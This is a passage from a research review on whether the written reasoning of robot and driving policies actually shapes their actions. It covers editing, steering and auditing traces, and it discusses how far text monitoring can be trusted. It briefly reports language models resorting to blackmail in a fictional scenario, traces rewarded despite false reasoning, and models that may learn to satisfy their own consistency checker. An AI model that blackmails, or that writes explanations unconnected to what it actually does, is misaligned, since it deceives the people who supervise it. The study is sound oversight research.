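Outcome rewards can also improve reasoning. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. But a trace could score high on both importance and sufficiency and still be false. One of the problems asks for the area between y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. The trace that Yu and colleagues print from the end of training instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5. The triangle's area is also 4.5, so an outcome reward would give this trace full credit.

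### Examples first, or extra rewards

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first was a small amount of SFT before reinforcement learning. They chose eight tasks on which both metrics had been close to zero, and had a stronger model write step-by-step solutions. The smaller model learned to imitate the reasoning in these examples but not the final answers. The approximate results after reinforcement learning were:

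| Examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy was about 30% without examples and between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. A few dozen good examples were apparently enough to give the model a way of reasoning that reinforcement learning could improve.

The second remedy adds one of the metrics to the reward:

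r = r_outcome + α · sufficiency, or r = r_outcome + β · causal importance

They measured causal importance at only ten points in each trace to save computation. Rewarding one metric generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. Sufficiency still rose under a stricter version of the metric that also deletes restatements of the question, so the model wasn't simply copying the question into its trace.

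The reward for causal importance still has a weakness, because text can influence an answer without making sense. One trace from a model trained this way lists about forty numbers with no visible connection to the puzzle and then gives 557 as the answer. The sufficiency reward is harder to satisfy with nonsense, but it requires two verifier calls for every attempt.

### Traces that contradict the answer

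In vision-language models, the final answer sometimes differs from the conclusion of the reasoning trace. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tracked this mismatch during GRPO training on about 47,000 counting and spatial-relation questions. The model was rewarded for correct answers and correct formatting. A separate model judged whether each trace supported its answer.

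Accuracy rose during training, but agreement between trace and answer generally declined. The size of the decline is uncertain because repeating a run with a different random seed sometimes changed the results more than changing the training data did. Zhao and colleagues call this agreement "faithfulness", but say it doesn't show whether the trace caused the answer.

They also examined five open models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same base model. Replacing the reasoning with a stock sentence raised accuracy in 12 of 25 comparisons, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in one. They then began some traces with a false statement about the image. The models that best kept their accuracy also wrote the most traces that disagreed with their answers, even without the false statement. These models may therefore have been robust partly because their answers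 depended little on the written reasoning. The closed models they tested, from OpenAI and Google, were both more robust and more consistent, so a model can have both qualities.

In *CORA*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem on a larger scale. They trained four models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and judged about 719,000 responses from the early, middle and late stages of training. The mismatch between traces and answers persisted throughout and often grew. In one example, a model was asked whether a traffic cone or a trailer was closer to the camera. It concluded in its trace that the trailer was closer, but it answered "traffic cone", which was correct.

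The most capable of the four models had mismatches in 8% of its responses on a test of visual perception and 16% on visual puzzles. The smallest had mismatches in 100% of its responses on the same puzzles, but many of these traces may have been vague rather than contradictory, because Cao and colleagues also count a trace as mismatched if it reaches no conclusion.

Their results also suggest why an outcome reward may not discourage mismatches. On the visual puzzles, the most capable model was right in about 78% of its mismatched responses and 75% of its matched ones, so a reward for correct answers should do little to discourage mismatches there. On the perception test, the figures are about 47% and 80%, so the reward should favor matching traces. This comparison is rough, because mismatches may be more common on harder questions, while GRPO compares attempts at the same question.

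Cao and colleagues then trained a small classifier to judge whether a trace supports its answer, and used its score as a second reward. For the most capable model, mismatches on the puzzles fell from 16.3% to 3.4%, and accuracy rose slightly, from 76.1% to 76.6%. They calculated separate advantages for correctness and consistency and gave consistency less weight. When they added the two rewards instead, mismatches almost disappeared, but accuracy fell to 75.3%. They think this is because most attempts at a question are equally correct late in training, so differences in consistency dominate the advantage. DeepThinkVLA's small format reward can also dominate the advantage when every attempt in a group succeeds.

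Zhao and colleagues tried a stricter rule that rewarded a correct answer only if the trace supported it. This kept traces and answers in agreement, but it failed when combined with training on true and false captions. In one test, the caption described carrot sticks as celery sticks. A model trained on true and false captions without the stricter rule looked at the image again and answered correctly. The model trained with both copied the caption into its trace and answered "celery sticks", which was consistent with its trace but wrong. Researchers have since tried similar consistency rewards in driving, which a later section covers.

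### How much of this applies to robots

These studies share the central feature of DeepThinkVLA's training, a reward that doesn't depend on what the reasoning means. But their models differ from a robot policy in several ways. Even in ALFWorld, the closest case, the model picks a written command and the simulator carries out the movement. A robot policy has to produce the movement itself, and much of what it learns from success may be unrelated to words.

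The severe collapse seen in the card game seems unlikely for DeepThinkVLA on LIBERO. Its policy starts reinforcement learning with a success rate of 96.8% rather than 3%, and a KL penalty keeps its text close to the SFT traces. Wei and colleagues' published loss has no such penalty. It is more plausible that the text gradually loses influence on the actions, because the policy can often succeed without it. The masking results in the previous section don't clearly show whether this happens.

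The benefit of learning from examples first may not carry over fully to robots. Yu and colleagues' examples work through a problem to find its answer, so a model that imitates them learns steps it can use. DeepThinkVLA learned from far more than 512 traces, but a model wrote those traces to explain movements that a demonstrator had already made.

Researchers could adapt both of their metrics to robots. For causal importance, they could cut a trace at ten points, decode an action chunk after each cut, and measure how much the movements differ from those decoded after the full trace. DeepThinkVLA decodes a chunk in a single pass, so this would take fairly little compute. Sufficiency would need a coarser standard, since no reader could recover seventy action values from a sentence. A verifier could instead use the trace to name the object and the next step.

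Tests like these could separate decay from harmless shortening. Suppose a policy once wrote sixty words before turning on a stove and now writes only a few:

| Short trace | Depends on the scene | Changes the movement | Tells a reader the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Turn the right knob", which the arm follows | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Turn the right knob", which the arm ignores | Yes | No | Yes |
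| "Continue with the task" | No | No | No |

The first trace has lost only unnecessary words. The second looks as good as the first but no longer affects the robot's actions, which only an intervention can reveal. The third has visibly decayed.

Causal importance could also falsely suggest decay here, because it averages over the whole trace. Suppose the first of ten tokens leaves the probability of the final answer at 0.1, the second raises it to 0.9, and the other eight are padding. The score is only 0.05, although the second token largely determined the answer. Deleting the padding would raise the score without changing what the model does. A fair comparison of early and late versions of a policy would therefore also record the largest change from any single cut, and include a cut before the first token.

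## Editing, deleting and replacing the reasoning of trained policies

The most direct way to find out whether a policy uses its reasoning trace is to change the trace and watch what the robot does. The network's weights, the camera image and the instruction stay the same, so a systematic change in the movement has to come from the text. Comparing separately trained policies doesn't isolate the effect of the text, and neither does watching a single policy without changing its trace.

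### Human corrections and early stopping

The first edits to a policy's reasoning were meant to help the robot. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) chose tasks on which their policy succeeded 32% of the time, such as picking up an unfamiliar object. A person could interrupt each attempt once, for example to say that the screwdriver was in the back right corner. ChatGPT then rewrote the reasoning trace to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the rewritten trace for five steps. With these interventions, the success rate rose to 80%.

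Any robot might do better with a person's help, so they also tried corrections on two policies that write no traces, OpenVLA and RT-2-X. For these, ChatGPT worked the correction into the instruction, and neither policy improved as much as the one that writes traces. The comparison suggests that the trace was an effective place to put a correction. However, they did not try misleading corrections, and warned that the policy could write one plan and carry out another.

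Their policy was trained by imitation alone, so a trace can guide the arm even if training included no reward for success. But its traces also gave more precise guidance than DeepThinkVLA's, including short commands such as "move left" and the positions of the gripper and objects in the image.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, interrupted the reasoning instead of correcting it. Their traces had a fixed series of parts, such as the plan, the current subtask and the next move. They forced the policy to act after the first i parts and measured how far that action was from the one it chose after the full trace:

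AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁

Here Aᵢ is the early action, A is the final action, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' components. They call AFᵢ action faithfulness. If the policy's action were fixed before it wrote anything, every AFᵢ would be zero.

Duan and colleagues tried to speed up reasoning without weakening its link to the action. Their fastest version reused old parts of the trace and updated them in the background, which cut the response time on LIBERO from 5.0 to 0.7 seconds. Its action faithfulness was generally lower than the original policy's, but its success rate was higher (77.5% vs. 70.3%).

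The measure is hard to interpret because the distance was notably low even when the policy wrote no reasoning, meaning that the action it chose without a trace was already fairly close to the final one. Duan and colleagues attribute this to their starting model, OpenVLA, which had learned to act without reasoning. The larger distances partway through the trace may therefore come partly from the policy's unfamiliarity with half-finished traces. The measure also doesn't record direction, so it doesn't show whether a movement follows the text or is merely disturbed by it.

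### Swapping the names of objects

Trinh and colleagues made a more controlled edit to DeepThinkVLA. Their entity swap replaces each object name in a text with another from a list of 29, and leaves every other word alone. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the swap to the instruction, the trace or both in the ten LIBERO-Goal tasks, with 600 attempts per condition:

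| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Swapped | The policy's own, written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Swapped | The one the policy writes from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

For the last condition, they ran the policy twice at every decision. They gave the first run the correct instruction, kept its trace and discarded its movements. They gave the second run the swapped instruction and that trace, so the correct instruction could reach the arm only through the trace.

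Supplying the correct trace raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 31.7 to 63.8. Trinh and colleagues registered this test before running the condition. All ten tasks improved, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. The ten tasks share one scene, so the policy could not have identified its goal from the image. This result is the best evidence so far that DeepThinkVLA's text can determine what its arm does.

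The improvement varied widely by task. Success at turning on the stove rose from 3.3% to 90.0%, but success at putting the wine bottle on the rack rose only from zero to 10.0%.

Trinh and colleagues had also hypothesized that the policy identifies which object to handle from the trace, not the instruction, and predicted that a correct trace would therefore bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal. The gap was 38.0 points, which falsified the hypothesis by their own criteria. The swapped instruction probably still influenced the arm directly, although some of the gap may have arisen because the conflict between the two texts disrupted the policy.

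When the instruction was correct, swapping names only in the trace lowered success by 20.8 points. Success fell on nine of the ten tasks, and treating the tasks as a sample gives a rough interval of 11 to 31 points for the drop. Trinh and colleagues give no significance test for the drop because they had measured it before writing their plan.

That figure doesn't show what the robot did when it failed. They looked at five recorded attempts to turn on the stove. In three, the swapped trace named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was in the scene, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the trace named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five attempts is a very small sample, but if the pattern holds, the 20.8 points understate how often the robot follows the trace when the named object is present, because most of the 29 names belong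 to objects that aren't in the LIBERO-Goal scene.

In an earlier run on all four suites, swapping names in the trace lowered success by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but only 6.2 on LIBERO-Spatial, 4.7 on LIBERO-Long and 3.2 on LIBERO-Object. The small drop on LIBERO-Object is a little surprising, because the instruction there has to specify which object goes in the basket. The policy may have learned to recognize the task from the scene, since each of the suite's ten tasks has its own.

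The swap also hurt performance more than shuffling the sentences, reversing direction words, inserting random tokens, adding padding or substituting a wrong trace written by a language model. Much of the trace's influence therefore seems to come from object names. The ranking may depend on how researchers scramble the text, though, because random text lowered the score on LIBERO-Goal by 36.6 points in Yin and colleagues' own test.

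### Correctability and actionability

To supervise a robot through its reasoning trace, a person must be able to correct the trace, and the correction must change what the robot does. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) calls reasoning correctable if a monitor can detect that it is going wrong and improve it while the policy is still writing. It calls reasoning actionable if the correction changes the robot's behavior in the intended direction.

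TRUST is a method that corrects traces automatically. It uses a second network, the value model, which takes the camera images and the words written so far and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. For the value model's training data, six traces per scene were sampled from the policy, and only the scenes whose traces contradicted one another were kept. Claude Opus 5 then judged each trace, counting it as correct only if it described the scene accurately and proposed suitable behavior. The value model was trained on about 49,000 driving traces and 47,000 manipulation traces.

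TRUST steps in only when the estimate falls below a threshold. It takes the ten most probable next tokens and gives each one, w, a new weight:

weight(w) = π(w) · exp( β · (g(w) − ḡ) )

π(w) is the probability the policy gave to the token, and g(w) is the value model's estimate, in log-odds, that the trace will turn out correct if w comes next. ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β sets the strength of the steering. The next token is then drawn at random according to these weights.

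Suppose the car is approaching a yellow arrow, and the policy gives "green" a probability of 0.8 and "yellow" 0.1. The value model estimates a 40% chance of a correct trace after "green" and 45% after "yellow", a difference of about 0.2 in log-odds. With β at 15, the setting for driving, this difference multiplies the odds of "yellow" over "green" by about 22. If these were the only two candidates, the policy would write "yellow" 73% of the time. A small difference in the value model's estimates can thus reverse a large difference in the policy's probabilities without changing the policy's weights.

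### Steering a car and a robot arm

On the driving model Alpamayo 1.5, steering raised the share of correct traces from 75.9% to 90.0%. Karnik and colleagues then tested the model on 888 clips in the AlpaSim simulator. On the 300 hardest clips, collisions fell from 46 to 32 (15.33% to 10.67%). Steering changes only the text, so the improvement must have come through the text unless it was chance.

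The benefit was limited to the hard clips. Over all 888 clips, the collision rate fell from 16.22% to 15.32%, which is not a significant difference. The number of collisions fell from 144 to 136, so collisions on the 588 clips outside the hard set rose from 98 to 104.

The choice of hard clips also favors steering somewhat. Karnik and colleagues picked clips on which the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded path, and a second drive through the same clips would probably go better even without steering. Another condition partly controls for this. In it, the policy wrote four complete traces and acted on the one the value model rated highest. The car strayed less in that condition too, but its collision rate on the hard clips stayed at 15.33%.

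The car's behavior also shifted toward what the text described. On the hard clips, steering increased the number of statements about braking from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total loss of speed after such statements nearly tripled.

DeepThinkVLA's traces could be corrected just as well. Steering raised the accuracy of its statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its choices of action from 68.8% to 85.9%. But over 1,509 attempts on LIBERO-Plus, the harder version of the benchmark, the success rate went from 78.86% to 78.26%.

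Steering changed the outcome of 145 attempts, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, so the arm had not simply ignored the text. The more accurate text evidently caused failures about as often as it prevented them. If the changes are independent, the true effect on success lies between about −2.2 and +1.0 points.

### Replacing DeepThinkVLA's traces

Karnik and colleagues completely replaced the reasoning traces in 100 attempts but kept the instruction correct. Some replacements were accurate, while others reversed one kind of claim, so that "is now holding" became "is now not holding".

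| Text the policy received | Success | Change from its own trace (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% | |
| Accurate trace | 89% | +3 (−2 to +8) |
| Grasp claims reversed | 87% | +1 (−4 to +6) |
| Object names changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to +7) |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% | +2 (−3 to +8) |
| Action choices reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to +10) |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to +9) |
| No trace | 91% | +5 (0 to +10) |

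The policy did at least as well with gibberish or no trace as with an accurate one. None of the differences is clearly distinguishable from zero, and 100 attempts are too few to rule out a real effect of several points. Still, a policy that acted on its written reasoning should have done much worse when the trace contained an instruction to release an object it needed to grasp.

The edits changed the gripper commands in 19% to 27% of the edited chunks, compared with the original attempt. But removing the trace changed about as many commands as correcting it did, and no edit changed the gripper's closest distance to its target by more than 1.3 millimeters on average. In a related count, covered in the next section, the gripper seldom carried out the grasps and releases described in the policy's trace.

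### How far the two DeepThinkVLA results agree

The results differ most for object names. When the instruction was correct, changing the object names in the trace lowered performance by 20.8 points in Trinh and colleagues' experiment and had no detectable effect in Karnik and colleagues'.

The choice of tasks explains much of the difference between the two results. Trinh and colleagues' main result comes from LIBERO-Goal, where the text matters most, while Karnik and colleagues' 1,509 steered attempts covered all four suites about equally. If their 100 replacement attempts had a similar mix, the losses that Trinh and colleagues measured on the four suites would predict an average loss of about 8 points, not 21. The interval for changed object names extends down to a loss of 5 points, so the two results are much closer but still don't quite agree.

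The sample size matters for the same reason. If the 100 attempts were split evenly across the suites, only 25 would come from LIBERO-Goal, and a 20-point loss there would mean five extra failures. Trinh and colleagues ran 600 attempts per condition on that suite alone.

The edits also differed in strength, which could explain some of the remaining gap. Trinh and colleagues replaced every object name in every trace, whereas Karnik and colleagues changed only one kind of claim and left traces without such a claim untouched.

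The 47.8-point rescue does not conflict with the results of Karnik and colleagues, who never gave the policy a wrong instruction. When the instruction is correct, the policy can do without its trace, as it could when Yin and colleagues masked the traces on standard LIBERO. Trinh and colleagues took away the correct instruction, so the trace was the only text that named the right object.

The corrections may also have missed the part of the trace that matters. Steering mainly fixed claims about the grasp and the next action, which the policy can often judge from the image. Object names were already correct in 94.4% of the unsteered traces, and steering did not improve them.

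A plausible explanation for both results is that DeepThinkVLA uses its trace partly as a second copy of the instruction. Naming an object in the trace can make the arm move toward it, especially when the scene allows several goals, but stating that the gripper is empty has little effect. If so, a supervisor might be able to redirect the robot to a different object by editing its trace, but could not reliably use the trace to tell it that it had failed to pick up the butter.

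This is still a conjecture, and changing the object names had no effect in the 100 attempts, which counts somewhat against it. A proper test would run both teams' edits on LIBERO-Goal, with several hundred attempts each, and record which object the arm approached.

These experiments reveal little about the effect of the outcome reward. Karnik and colleagues tested the version of DeepThinkVLA trained by reinforcement learning. Yin and colleagues expected that training to link the trace to success, but the tests showed that the link was weak for most kinds of claim. Neither team made the same edits to the version trained only by imitation, so the reward could have strengthened or weakened the link.

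### Further tests on driving models

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, inserted false sentences into the traces of Alpamayo 1.5 as it drove in the CARLA simulator. On an empty road, a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian shortened the path the model planned for the next two seconds by 0.35 meters. A sentence about a stopped car shortened it by 0.39 meters, and one about accelerating lengthened it by 0.08 meters. When they repeated the sentence about the stopped car at every step, the model was 20 meters behind its normal position after six seconds.

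The researchers then put real obstacles on the road and told the model that the way was clear. The car stopped every time without this false text, but when the model was given the text, the car hit a pedestrian near the curb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. The text could override what the cameras showed, but only when the obstacle was fairly inconspicuous.

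A policy that follows its text also acts on the mistakes in it, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between faithfulness and robustness. They caution that their figures are probably upper bounds. Alpamayo learned from real footage, so CARLA's images were unfamiliar, and a model that interprets camera images poorly may rely more on its text.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested the Alpamayo models on 349 recorded events in the format they were built for. For each edit, they measured the average distance between the path the model predicted from the edited trace and the path it predicted from its own. They then subtracted the same measurement for a harmless paraphrase:

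Δ = D(path after edit, original path) − D(path after paraphrase, original path)

The subtraction removes changes that any rewording would cause. For scale, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

| Change | Alpamayo R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rewritten as a different one | 0.48 m | 0.64 m |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.10 m | 0.60 m |
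| Decision copied from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m |
| Trace replaced with filler | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Trace deleted | 0.22 m | 0.01 m |
| Cameras blanked | 3.24 m | 3.28 m |

For Alpamayo 1.5, changing the decision in the text moved the path 14% to 19% as far as blanking the cameras did. The text therefore influenced the path, but much less than the images did.

Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning trace changed its path little more than paraphrasing the trace did. Someone who tried only deletion would have wrongly concluded that the model ignores its text. Masking a robot arm's trace could be misleading in the same way.

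*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion about the same model, Alpamayo 1.5. Inserting instructions to brake hard, turn or accelerate sharply left the path nearly unchanged whenever the model could see the road or its own recent motion. The paper reports no measurable influence from the model's text in any configuration, and suggests that driving models produce their text in parallel with the path.

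That explanation is hard to reconcile with Alpamayo's design, in which inserted text can affect the path through the action expert. Nguyen and colleagues and Manalu and colleagues both found that it did, and Karnik and colleagues' steering changed how the car drove. Results from three methods therefore indicate that the text has some influence, and "none" is the least likely answer, although it remains unclear why *CausalDriveBench* found no effect.

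The two Alpamayo versions also allow a rough comparison of training methods. R1 learned by imitation, and 1.5 had reinforcement learning as well. In both studies, 1.5 responded more strongly to changes in meaning. In CARLA, the sentence about the stopped car shortened R1's path by only 0.07 meters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference between the versions to reinforcement learning.

This is weak support for outcome rewards, however. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the reinforcement learning for Alpamayo 1.5 was specifically meant to make the text and the action agree. They also report that 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data, whereas Manalu and colleagues describe the two versions as differing only in the last stage of training.

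### How edits can mislead

A large effect does not show that the policy responded to the edit's meaning. Nguyen and colleagues found this with ORION, a driving model that answers three questions about the scene before it plans a path. They took one set of answers that ORION had written and inserted it at other moments. The answers recommended keeping speed, but inserting them shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 meters. Shuffling the words gave almost the same result, 0.43 meters. Replacing the answers with the word "depicts", repeated to the same length, shortened the path by 0.85 meters.

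Sentences about a pedestrian in the lane, by contrast, made ORION drive faster than normal. The text clearly affected the path, but through some pattern learned in training rather than through the words' meaning. If Nguyen and colleagues had tried only the first set of answers, they might have concluded that ORION's reasoning controlled its braking.

Manalu and colleagues found something similar in ORION and in another driving model, AutoVLA. Deleting the reasoning text or replacing it with filler generally moved the models' paths much further than changing its meaning did.

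Unnatural text can also make a policy's reasoning look less important than it is. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave language models a fictional scenario in which they could resort to blackmail. They then inserted sentences that should have discouraged blackmail, such as expressions of doubt, into the models' reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning traces had effects close to zero on average. When the model itself generated a sentence with the same meaning at the same point, the effect was much larger, and some kinds of sentences stopped blackmail altogether.

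Their language models could keep writing after an edit and ignore or correct it. DeepThinkVLA moves as soon as its trace ends, so it can't do this until its next trace. Unfamiliar text may still have odd effects. In one of Trinh and colleagues' swapped traces, the robot had to rotate the knob on the cream cheese, a task unlike anything in the training data.

The main results on DeepThinkVLA are less vulnerable to this problem. In the rescue experiment, the policy itself had generated the correct trace for the scene in front of it. Steering chose each word from the policy's own ten most likely candidates. Awkward wording is therefore a poor explanation for why accurate traces did not improve success.

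Inserting text can itself cause errors. Trinh and colleagues discovered afterward that their inserted traces had duplicate markers at the beginning and end. The markers contained no information about which object to handle, so they can't explain why the rescue worked, but they may have changed the size of the effect. In a single check, reinserting the policy's own trace altered the first movement by up to 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest shift in position. When Nguyen and colleagues ran the same check on many drives, the Alpamayo models' paths did not change at all.

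*More Than Meets the Eye?* reports that removing the reasoning barely affected driving plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route affected them a lot. Manalu and colleagues point out that these comparisons were between models trained with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether a given model follows the reasoning it writes.

Edits to the reasoning are most informative when the new text calls for a different movement and researchers record whether the robot makes it. If they record only the success rate, they can't distinguish a robot that follows a wrong name in the text from one that fumbles because the text is strange, since both fail the task.

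## Audits that compare what policies say with what they do

Some studies collect a policy's reasoning traces and movements without altering the policy, then check whether each trace fits the scene and whether the movement fits the trace. A person who supervises a robot by reading its traces makes the same comparison. It requires no access to the policy's network, but someone has to decide what counts as a match, and the results depend heavily on that decision.

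### What a score of 42.5% measures

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran Alpamayo R1 three times on each of 100 recorded driving scenes. They report an overall fidelity of 42.5%, which equals the average of two other scores, entity fidelity and action fidelity, over the 282 outputs for which they had data on nearby objects. They conclude that the traces match the scene less than half the time, but the 42.5% is not the share of traces that were correct.

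Entity fidelity compares the objects a trace mentions with the objects around the car:

Entity fidelity = (objects mentioned and present) / (objects mentioned or relevant)

A program searched the traces for keywords and used each object's position to decide whether it was relevant. A pedestrian, for example, counted as relevant within 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and 15 meters to either side. Each trace was scored on the share of relevant objects it named, and the average was 35.3%. If the car is following a van, with a person on the sidewalk and another car in the next lane, the trace "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" is true and gives the right reason, but it scores 33% because it names only one of the three relevant objects.

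NVIDIA trained the model to write traces that include only the factors that directly influence the driving decision, using an annotation process described in its paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025). Mayumu and colleagues count one missed pedestrian in each of 94 outputs, a third of the 282 total. Some of these pedestrians may have been irrelevant to the maneuver and others may have been in danger, but every miss counts the same in the score.

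Invented objects were rarer, with 25 instances (8.9%), but the check was lenient. It counted any vehicle ahead of the car as a lead vehicle if it was less than 4 meters to the left or right, no matter how far ahead it was, so a vehicle in the next lane could count.

Action fidelity, which is 1 if the planned path carries out the stated action and 0 otherwise, averaged 49.6%. A path counted as a stop only if the car's speed at the end was below 0.5 meters per second. By this rule, the car continued in 37.9% of the cases where the trace announced a stop. But a car that brakes steadily from 15 meters per second at 2 meters per second squared is still moving at 2.2 meters per second when the 6.4-second path ends. The rule would count it as continuing even though it was stopping. It would do the same for a car that stopped at a sign and then drove on.

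The 37.9% probably also rests on few cases. Mayumu and colleagues report 50 mismatches in which the trace included a plan to stop or slow down but the car continued. If these are all the failures of both kinds, the published percentages fit only 11 failures among 29 planned stops and 39 among 126 planned decelerations. With 11 of 29, the true rate could be from about 23% to 56%. Some of the 29 may be repeat runs of the same scene, which would make the uncertainty larger.

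Their score for reasoning-action consistency, 48.3%, is the hardest to interpret because they give no formula for it. They rate 53.3% of outputs as having low consistency but don't state a threshold. Yet every action they list separately scored above the average, from 62.1% for stopping to 100% for keeping the lane, and they count only 78 mismatches, too few to account for all the low scores. Traces in which the program recognized no action may have scored zero, in which case the result would partly reflect which words the program recognizes.

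In 88 of the 100 scenes, the three runs produced different explanations, although only the random seed had changed. In the one part of the audit that altered the input, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera image and covered a tenth of it. The path changed in 97.7% of 265 valid runs, and in 14.3% it changed while the trace stayed the same. They call these cases silent failures, because someone who monitored only the text would miss the change. But they don't report how often the path changes between runs with the original image, so it isn't clear how many of the changes were caused by altering it. An explanation such as "Keep distance to the lead vehicle" could also still be the right reason for a slightly different path.

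The audit can't show what outcome rewards do to reasoning, because R1 learned by imitation alone.

### Human judgments and automatic rules

In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) had people judge 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, which was trained with reinforcement learning. The annotators first assessed each trace without seeing the path. To pass, a trace had to describe the scene accurately, propose a safe maneuver and give a coherent reason for it. One hundred passed. Of the 50 that failed, 43 contained claims that the camera images didn't support, such as describing a vehicle in the next lane as the lead vehicle.

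The annotators then compared the 100 acceptable traces with their paths. In 26 cases the path contradicted, omitted or clearly departed from the stated maneuver. This isn't an estimate of the rate in ordinary driving, because Yu, Feng and Elbaum chose the pairs to cover many kinds of scenes and maneuvers. One annotator labeled most of the pairs alone, although a second agreed on consistency in all ten that both labeled.

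They used these labels to test automatic methods of scoring:

| Method | Inconsistent pairs found (of 26) | Consistent pairs wrongly flagged (of 74) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrases and thresholds | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the path's coordinates | 18 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, also given the car's position in its lane | 21 | 4 |

The fixed rules flagged 22 pairs, so an audit that relied on them would have reported 22% inconsistency. That is close to the human figure of 26%, even though most of the flagged pairs were consistent. A plausible overall rate is therefore little evidence that a scoring method works.

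Many of the errors came from the shape of the road. In one scene, the trace called for a nudge to the left around a trash bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 meters right of center to 0.54 meters left of it. But the road curved right, so the path ended 6.58 meters to the right of the car's initial heading, which looks like a contradiction. The rule that Mayumu and colleagues used for turns also measures sideways movement without reference to the lane, so it could produce the same kind of error.

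Of the 26 inconsistent paths, 19 were safe and 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 unsafe paths among the 74 consistent ones. An inconsistency can therefore be a useful warning that a path may be unsafe, even if it doesn't show how the model chose that path.

### What the makers publish

NVIDIA has published one consistency score, in *Alpamayo-R1*. A program converts the predicted path into simple actions, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the maneuver described in the reasoning trace. The trace scores 1 if both speed and steering match and 0 otherwise, including when the program can't identify the maneuver. The average was 0.62 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.85 after reinforcement learning with rewards for good reasoning and for this agreement.

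The paper describes the program as a source of reward and doesn't give a separate evaluation method. If NVIDIA used the same program for both, the model may partly have learned to satisfy the program's rules. The fixed rules in the table above use the same set of actions, with phrases and thresholds that Yu, Feng and Elbaum chose. Those rules missed 17 of the 26 inconsistencies. NVIDIA's score also comes from a 0.5-billion-parameter model tested on internal data, so it doesn't directly describe the 10-billion-parameter models that outside researchers can download.

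NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published a comparable score for Alpamayo 1.5 or Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* credits reinforcement learning with improvements in reasoning quality, "alignment" and other areas, and the reference page *LLM Info* mentions public benchmarks for driving and for reasoning quality. A model could do well on both kinds of benchmark even if its explanations had little to do with its driving. Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a consistency score for Gemini Robotics 1.5 or 2.5 either, although it promoted version 1.5 partly on its readable reasoning.

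### The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Foutter and colleagues compared two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving samples. One version was trained only by imitation, and the other was also trained by reinforcement learning. An annotator looked at the camera image and both versions' reasoning traces, and judged whether the traces differed in substance and whether each one fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the expert's, measuring sideways error and error along the direction of travel separately.

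Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when it also produced a better trace. But it often reduced that error when neither trace fit the scene, and even when the annotator preferred the imitation-only version's trace. When the two traces were similar, the improvement in error along the direction of travel was about the same whether or not they fit the scene. The imitation-only version did better only when the traces differed and neither fit the scene.

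Better driving with unchanged or worse text is what we would expect if training can improve the path directly, but it doesn't prove that the path ignores the text. Reinforcement learning may have taught the model to carry out the same sentence, such as "slow down for the lead vehicle," more accurately.

The sample is also small for such a detailed comparison. The annotator's judgments divide the 200 samples into as many as eight groups, which would leave about 25 in each. With 25 samples, the share in which one version wins has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and driving "weak and inconclusive". The comparison probably doesn't test outcome rewards alone, either. NVIDIA's extra rewards for reasoning and consistency should, if anything, have tied the text more closely to the path.

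### A gripper that seldom does what the trace announces

Karnik and colleagues made a similar comparison for the version of DeepThinkVLA trained by reinforcement learning, using its attempts on LIBERO-Plus. In 81% of its traces, they found keywords indicating an intent to grasp or release something. For each of these traces, they compared how wide the gripper was open before and during the next ten-step action chunk, and counted a change of more than 2 millimeters as movement.

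| Movement in the next chunk | Share of stated intents |
|---|---|
| In the stated direction | 9.0% |
| In the opposite direction | 14.9% |
| None detected | 76.1% |

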